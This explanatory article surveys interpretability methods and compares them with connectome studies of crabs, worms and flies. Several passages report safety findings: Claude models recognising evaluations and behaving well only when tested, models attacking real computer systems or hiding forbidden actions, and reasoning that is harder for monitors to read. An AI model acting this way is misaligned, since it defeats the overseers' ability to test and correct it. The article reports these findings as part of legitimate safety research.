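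Each graph also covers only one prompt. On a new prompt, different features are active and the corrections and attention patterns change, so researchers have to build and interpret another graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried to avoid this by reading the transcoder's weights directly, since these are the same for every prompt. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but interference generally made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

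Several groups have since rebuilt the method for other models. According to Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, an open-source library now supports small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Outsiders can repeat the analysis on these models with full access to the weights, which they do not have for Claude.

### How well the account of addition explains the model

The graphs are most useful for predicting the effects of interventions. Replacing one entry in the addition table changed a citation from 1995 to 1998, and replacing one state with another changed the capital the model named. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model often selected a rhyming word before it began the line ending with that word. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the line in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This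 supports their account of planning, although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Predicting what the model will do on new inputs is harder. Someone who knows about the two paths can predict that an error in the estimate will tend to change the answer by a multiple of ten, while an error in the last digit will not. But they couldn't have predicted that the same feature would help to date a chemistry paper. Lindsey and colleagues had to search through texts to find this, and they leave to future work the question of how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

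The explanation of how the model adds 36 and 59 fits into two lines of a table because it leaves out the error nodes, the attention patterns and most of the features. An explanation of everything the model does would need the transcoder's 30 million features and their connections, as well as the error nodes and attention patterns, so the method has not yet produced a compact description of the model.

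Nobody has rebuilt this adder by hand and put it back into Claude 3.5 Haiku. A programmer could easily write a program that estimates a sum, looks up its last digit and combines the two, but the table doesn't show how to extract the numbers from a citation or how precise the estimate has to be for each pair. The full replacement model is closer to a reconstruction, but training produced it, and in the 18-layer test model it agreed with the original on only half of the selected prompts.

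### Reading concepts without the mechanism

In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool with a narrower purpose, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words a model is ready to use at a given point in its calculation, and it can be applied to the residual stream at any layer and position.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian, a grid of gradients with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. They average it over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

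J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and then apply the table W_U, which the model itself uses to turn its final stream into scores for tokens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One fixed table and the usual last step replace the whole calculation after layer ℓ.

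Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in a single prompt. If a change raises the score of "nine" by 3 in some contexts and has no effect in others, the average is still positive. If it raises the score by 3 in half the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens would miss a direction that affects the score in every context.

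When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. With other prompts, it showed words for a bug in code, or for the function of a protein given only as a sequence.

They then tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. They could swap the strengths of two words' directions in the stream and leave everything else unchanged, or suppress the whole set of word directions. With these directions suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it couldn't write out the steps. This is better evidence than a list of plausible words because it connects the readings to particular abilities.

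If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. To test this, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement.

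The paper compares these representations to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, mentions headlines suggesting that Anthropic had found consciousness. The paper itself takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and it lists clear differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of recurrent loops within a single pass.

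The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly unusable in roughly the first third of the layers. The vocabulary also contains more tokens than the stream has numbers, so many combinations of word directions add up to the same activation, and the activation alone doesn't determine which combination is right. The researchers prefer combinations of a few words, but they acknowledge that their limit on the number of words is somewhat arbitrary.

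Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the noise came from the averaging, because gradients from some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the result. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It more reliably found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning.

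Neither lens shows how the model arrived at a concept. In the addition example, a reading of "95" partway through the model would show that the answer was available there, but not the two paths that led to it. The lens can still help show whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. In Anthropic's safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, and removing these representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

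### Two teams change their goals

Researchers in this field originally hoped for much more than such readings. As testingthewaters recalls, an influential 2021 paper compared their task to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote of a highly precise "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on which success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

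The DeepMind team's main example is a safety check of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to trace the circuit the model uses to recognise a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, pointed out that this kind of simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

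The DeepMind team gave difficulty as one reason for the change, writing that progress in the field was real but partial and that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and regretted measuring success by reconstruction error because nobody knew how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. The team were more cautious in their post, writing that ambitious goals might still work with more time and investment.

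The other reason was that AI was advancing quickly. New models had created new safety problems and new opportunities to work on them, and the team wanted results soon enough to matter. One commenter on the post objected that scientists rarely make their most important discoveries by working back from a practical goal, since Newton and Darwin could not have planned for the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps.

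A year later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

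One of Lindsey's reasons concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer, which developers read for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore need to inspect activations to catch problems they could once have caught by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic also needed the team to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

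### The case for continuing

Within days of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for full explanation in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues that can add up to a misleading picture. A programmer who uses a proper debugger often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new system will break it.

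Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has an exact definition of it. He thinks researchers can still measure progress, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, or by removing everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise. Gao sees this as a reason to work towards stricter measures, because a field can make progress when it has a clear test and room to improve on it. The zero scores also show how far researchers were from a full explanation in late 2025.

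A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could reach the goal even in principle, because a model contains more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Looking up details for each question doesn't solve the problem, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. This is also difficult in practice because some parts compensate when others fail. The objection is strong against an explanation that guarantees every answer, but weaker against a general theory that lets people ignore most of the detail, as engineers do when they reason about a chip without following every transistor.

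Another commenter asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's possible inputs and still have no explanation of the whole. This is a practical concern for attribution graphs because each graph explains a single prompt. Even with a million correct graphs, researchers would still need to find what the graphs have in common before they could say anything about a new prompt.

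The two teams' decisions are only indirect evidence about whether a production model can be fully explained. Urgency could justify them even if full explanation were certain to succeed eventually. If a complete account would take ten years, a team that expected to need safety tools within 18 months would still be right to work on something else. DeepMind also cites difficulty, and this carries some weight because the team had tried the ambitious approach with considerable resources. But its most detailed account of failure concerns sparse autoencoders, which are only one way of dividing a model into parts.

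DeepMind's announcement also came before most of the evidence that individual units are often readable. Cammarata drew the opposite conclusion from that evidence in October 2026, writing that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Anthropic's researchers had published encouraging results on units by the time Lindsey described the new priorities. The team still did not make full decomposition its main goal again, which fits with the fact that more readable units don't explain how the units interact. But the shift in priorities had begun earlier, for urgent reasons, so it is not a judgment on the new results.

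Both decisions concern very large models, and studying smaller ones would avoid some of the difficulty. ARC argues that researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones. Its 432-parameter network doesn't recognise citations or plan poems, but no one has yet explained it completely.

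## Language models trained to have few connections

A small network can be hard to explain because its task has no simple solution, or because training spread a simple solution over many connections. Ordinary training does little to prevent this spreading. It leaves nearly all weights nonzero, so each hidden unit of a language model reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. Dense connections may make a network harder to explain, since most of the units that ARC couldn't explain in its 432-parameter network had denser connections than the ones it could.

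One way to separate the two causes is to train language models with very few connections and see whether they are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with transformers that write Python code.

### Forcing weights to zero

After every training step, the program kept the weights farthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. A connection could return if a later update moved its weight far enough from zero. The program kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

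A sparse model can be made wider without adding nonzero weights, which leaves each unit with fewer connections. The model kept one dense part, a full table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. This table is easy to interpret, and because of it the sparse weights did not have to store common pairs of tokens.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every node, meaning a hidden unit, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation. A second round of training left the weights alone and adjusted the switches to lower

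task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

They took the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The switches had the same settings for every prompt, so each circuit covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicts Python code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

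### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on one attention head, which computes a query at the current position and a key and value at each earlier position. The head copies more of an earlier position's value when the product of the query and that position's key is larger.

| Part | Activation | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | Positive at either kind of opening mark | Detects that a mark opened here |
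| Second hidden unit | Positive at a double mark, negative at a single one | Records which kind it was |
| Key | Follows the first unit | Draws attention to the opening mark |
| Value | Follows the second unit | Supplies the kind of mark to copy |
| Query | Roughly constant | Looks for an opening mark |

Suppose the text opens with a single quotation mark, and the second unit has the value −1 there. Several tokens later, the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is large, and copies the −1. A negative value raises the score of the single closing mark, and a positive value raises the score of the double one.

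The constant query is an approximation. Fixing it at one value for all the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel marks opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would work. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

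Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it made the predicted mistake. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they had learned a similar method.

The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, including these two, and chose all three because they seemed simple. Each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

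### The cost, and an attempt to avoid it

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the method's main limitations.

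Because of these drawbacks, the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones, so they tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and every hidden layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and good predictions from runs that began in one model and finished in the other.

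The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that tracks whether a quotation mark is single or double, and changed its value from double to single. They then translated this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second experiment changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and had a weaker effect.

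This shows that the two channels have counterparts in the dense model that influence its answers. Two examples are not enough to establish whether the dense model reaches those answers by the same steps. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computing power.

### Whether the small circuits are real

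Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was less.

Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The equivalent task with "she" and "he" needed about 10 nodes. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model predict its training text, so the program had evidently assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

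Pruning could also leave a circuit that used the wrong rule for a real task. In "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned with prompts that always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

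Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones. The criticism most weakens the 16-fold figure, which depends entirely on what pruning finds. It weakens the account of bracket counting less, because that account correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

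In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They ablated a weight, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing them. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new passages.

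| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the Python model, one unit that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight with a clear but more abstract role would fail the test.

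### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

The single weights of a dense model may be unreadable even if the model contains simple mechanisms. Take a table of weights with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two simpler tables:

- the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which respond to the sum of the two inputs;
- the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which respond to their difference.

For the inputs (1, 1), the original table and the first of the simpler tables both give (4, 4), while the second simpler table gives zero. The first simpler table is therefore enough to explain this result, even though all four original weights contribute to it.

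Parameter decomposition looks for pieces like these in a trained model without changing the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied Goodfire's version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An earlier version, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), had not been used on a complete language model. The method writes each table of weights as a sum:

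W ≈ u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + u3·v3ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to another, u. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then lowers a loss with five terms:

loss = β1·A + β2·R + β3·N + β4·F + β5·D

A measures how much the model's output changes when the program weakens unnecessary pieces in the most damaging combination it can find, and R measures the change when it weakens them at random. N is the total necessity of the pieces, so lowering it leaves fewer in use. F further penalizes pieces that are needed often, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. D is the size of whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights.

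The search for damaging combinations addresses the kind of problem Drori found. Suppose one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary under a simple test. Under the stricter test, both count as necessary because removing only one of them changes the score.

The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed at each token. When the researchers varied the limit over an eightfold range in further runs, the number of pieces used hardly changed, whereas transcoders kept filling larger dictionaries with more specific features. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features, and they also worked for attention. One pair directs attention to recent tokens through several heads at once.

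The reconstruction was much less complete than these numbers suggest. With every piece active, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 82% of its training. With only the necessary pieces active, it did about as well as it had after 8% to 12%. A longer search for damaging ablations could still wreck the output by removing only pieces that the method had judged unnecessary. A reply to *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong post announcing the work, adds that the method would have trouble separating mechanisms that are all in use at every token.

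Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket, a task much like closing a quotation mark. Early attention carries information about the opening bracket forward, and the next attention layer attends specifically to opening marks. When they ablated that second layer's output pieces, the model still predicted some kind of closing bracket, but its probability for the correct one fell from 55% to 2%.

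Their graph for this prompt has 158 pieces. When they dropped the requirement that the graph withstand damaging ablations, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket. For a sentence about a princess who lost her crown, the numbers were 150 and 6. The six-piece graph left out pathways that favour other words, so it gave "her" a probability of 90%, compared with 59% in the full model.

The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the direction that one piece writes to so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen a task that suited their method. They acknowledge that their graphs show which pieces influence which others but not the function that turns one piece's activation into another's, so the computation is only partly explained.

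### How much dense connections explain

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as a weight in the dense one, so dense connections make individual weights much harder to read. Other design choices also affect readability. Changes to InceptionV1's architecture made its deep layers more readable, and *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) found circuits with a median of 12 units after limiting how many units could be active at once.

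How much dense connections complicate a whole circuit is harder to determine. The sparse model's quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and the dense model's bracket graph has 158 pieces, but much of that gap comes from the stricter test used on the dense model. Under a more lenient test, closer to OpenAI's, the dense model needed only 14 pieces. The parts and tasks differ, so the two models may not be equally simple, but a dense model can look almost as simple as a sparse one if researchers first find suitable parts and then use a lenient test.

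Some of the difficulty remained in the sparse models. For more complicated tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in a sparse model, or that their models were too narrow to give every concept its own node. They also accept that there may be no simple description of how more capable models do complex tasks. The sparse models so far write simple Python or short stories, so they don't reveal how large a circuit for planning a rhyme would be, even without unnecessary connections.

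## Nervous systems whose wiring has been mapped

Each nerve cell, like each unit in OpenAI's sparse models, connects to only a small share of the others. In a few small animals, researchers have traced nearly all of these connections to produce a connectome, the biological counterpart of an artificial network's wiring diagram. But researchers still have to measure, one experiment at a time, much of what anyone can read from an artificial network's file.

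A nerve cell holds a voltage across its membrane. In many cells, when this voltage rises above a threshold, it sets off a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to the cell's contacts with other cells, called synapses. There the cell releases a chemical that either raises the next cell's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition).

### The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these cells produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts of spikes in turn. A full cycle takes about 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Biologists can keep the ganglion working in a dish, find the same cells in every animal and record from them with electrodes. They know which cells connect to which, but they have not measured all the synapse strengths and membrane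 properties in any single animal.

The rhythm can be explained well in words. One group is a pacemaker that bursts without outside input and inhibits the other two groups, LP and PY. When the inhibition stops, both rebound and start to fire. LP starts before PY, partly because the pacemaker inhibits LP mainly through fast synapses and PY mainly through slow ones.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set its synapses and cells to get this result. They reduced each group to one model cell with eight conductances, which are measures of how easily particular currents cross the membrane. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Of the seven synapses between the groups, four could have any of five strengths, from absent to overwhelming, and the three synapses onto PY could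 have any of six. The number of possible circuits was:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The researchers spent several months simulating all of them and compared the output with recordings from 99 lobsters. They used 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, and required each feature to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
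|---|---|---|
| Regular bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that met the stricter requirement had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength from absent to overwhelming. Only the synapse from LP to PY was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms, although every conductance they compared differs at least threefold.

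Circuits with identical synapse strengths could also produce different rhythms. In one set of five, only the cells differed. One circuit produced a normal rhythm, another reversed the order of LP and PY, and in a third the pacemaker and PY fell silent. So even with a wiring map that gave the exact strength of every synapse, a researcher could not tell whether a circuit produces the normal rhythm, or work out the strengths from a recording of that rhythm alone.

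Many different circuits can produce the same behaviour, which is a different problem from that of the tiny logic networks, where many explanations fitted one network. This variety of circuits causes trouble when biologists combine measurements from several animals. Suppose, for illustration, that a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 4. An animal with values of 1 and 4 and another with 4 and 1 would both have the rhythm. Their averages are 2.5 and 2.5, with a product of 6.25, so a model built from the averages would not produce it. Researchers who study an artificial network avoid this problem because they can read every weight from the same copy.

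The simulations show which circuits could work, but real animals might use only a few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is suitable for deciding how animals build their circuits. Prinz and colleagues call their models semi-realistic and note that the true range might also be narrower because a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators change how its cells and synapses behave. But their conclusion doesn't rest on simulations alone, since biologists had already measured membrane currents in the same identified cell and found severalfold differences between animals.

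Later models have given similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of a circuit's 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their permitted range, even though the researchers had required similar timing. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells themselves. If that holds in animals, a wiring map omits the properties that most affect the rhythm.

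Circuits that look the same can respond differently when disturbed. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), cells with very different internal settings can behave alike in isolation but react unpredictably to an identical change. A biologist who can explain the normal rhythm may therefore be unable to predict what an intervention will do to a particular crab. Disturbances can also be useful, because they reveal differences that can't be seen in the normal rhythm. For example, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a rhythmic circuit shifts its timing, which can reveal how strongly individual cells are connected.

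### A worm with every connection listed

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists have named each one. In 1986 they published its wiring diagram, the first for a whole nervous system. They have since mapped more worms and recorded which genes the cells use. The diagram has helped them explain how particular circuits turn sensations into movements. But it doesn't show how fast a connection acts, and it often leaves unclear how strong the connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

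Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these missing properties directly. They bred worms whose nerve cells respond to light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. Every 30 seconds, they activated one cell with a focused beam and filmed the others. Using 113 awake but immobilized worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of cells, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

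In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one cell had an effect on the other that passed a strict statistical test. The effect may have travelled through other cells, and such indirect routes can also cancel a direct connection. Suppose cell A excites C with a strength of 2 and B with a strength of 1, while B inhibits C with a strength of 2. If signals add up, the direct route contributes 2 to C and the route through B contributes 1 × −2 = −2. C does not respond to A, although the wiring diagram has a strong connection between them.

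To allow for such indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole experiment. They took the strengths of the connections from the number of synapses and the signs from gene activity. They then compared simulated with measured responses using:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0, so it predicted the strength of a cell's response less accurately than the average did. Pairs with large predicted responses still tended to have larger measured ones. But some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

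The poor agreement may have arisen because the model had the wrong strengths and signs. The cell type AFD, for example, has the chemical machinery to inhibit AIY, but excites it overall because it also releases other signals. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the model's strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections that were in the diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

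Part of the remaining difference came from signals that don't use the wiring. Nerve cells can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Biologists already knew that these molecules can slowly change how excitable a cell is, but in the worm they also triggered responses in less than a second, much as ordinary synapses do.

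The researchers tested this explanation in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. In ordinary worms, activating a cell called RID produced strong responses in three types of cell that the anatomical model predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers also searched the whole dataset and found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, a number they consider a minimum. Anatomy predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms, which is expected if the mutation removes signals that the wiring diagram omits. The prediction for the mutants was still poor, so neuropeptides explain only part of the disagreement.

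Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the worm's changing state. The same stimulation didn't always produce a response, and the response could change sign. The comparison also depended on the model's assumptions about timing, and the genetic changes had left the worms much slower than normal. These limitations make it hard to say how much of the mismatch is due to the diagram. They matter less for RID, because the three cell types' failure to respond in mutants doesn't depend on any simulation.

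Randi and colleagues then used their measurements to predict which cells would be active together without stimulation. These predictions were better than those from synapse counts or the anatomical model. The measured map can help predict what the worm's brain will do, but it doesn't explain how the brain does it, because each entry combines the effects of every route between two cells.

More recent work has tried to combine the two kinds of data for a smaller part of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the stimulation experiment in a simulation of the core cells that switch the worm between moving forwards and backwards. Without a stimulus, the simulated cells settle into a state that favours moving forwards, a bias biologists have also reported in real worms.

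### The fruit fly's brain as a simulation

In 2024, a consortium published the first wiring diagram of an entire adult brain, that of a female fruit fly. Computers traced the cells through electron microscope images and people corrected the results. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the current version contains 139,255 nerve cells and 2,701,601 connections, excluding the weakest ones. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* notes that this small brain lets a fly see, hear, navigate, form long-term memories and interact with other flies.

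Before this map existed, modellers had to guess much of the wiring. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes two simulations that used about 15% of the fly's nerve cells and estimated connections partly from how close the cells were to each other. The simulations had little success predicting the activity of specific cells.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the new map to simulate 127,400 cells with one simple rule for all of them. Each cell has a voltage v, which starts at a resting value of −52 millivolts, and a synaptic input g:

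dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The input, g, pushes a cell's voltage away from rest. Over time, g decays to zero and the voltage drifts back to rest. When another cell fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from that cell, rising if the synapses are excitatory and falling if they are inhibitory. A cell fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and the voltage then resets to rest. Under these equations, a single incoming spike can make a resting cell fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so a cell usually needs several spikes close together.

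Shiu and colleagues took the signs from predictions of which chemical each cell releases, and took most of the other numbers from earlier studies. The only value they were free to choose was the 0.275 millivolts. They did not train the model or give it a goal. They activated a few sensory cells and followed the spikes through the map.

The researchers mainly tested the simulation on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor nerve cell called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing cells at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. After the researchers randomly reassigned the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This control shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on having many connected cells.

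They then used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the resulting proboscis movements with the model's predictions.

| Model's prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 does not fire | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 types, or 95%. Most cells have nothing to do with feeding, so always predicting no movement would have been right for 87%. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 in the first row are therefore more impressive than the overall score. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in total, and 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

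The model also predicted that a group of taste cells, named Ir94e after one of their receptors, suppresses MN9, but not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. These findings corrected an earlier suggestion that the cells attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

For grooming, the model made a prediction that does not follow from the direct connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antennae connect to a cell called aBN1, which helps start grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, the group with 78 also excites three cells that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets aBN1 respond to that group. Nobody had yet tested this part of the explanation in flies.

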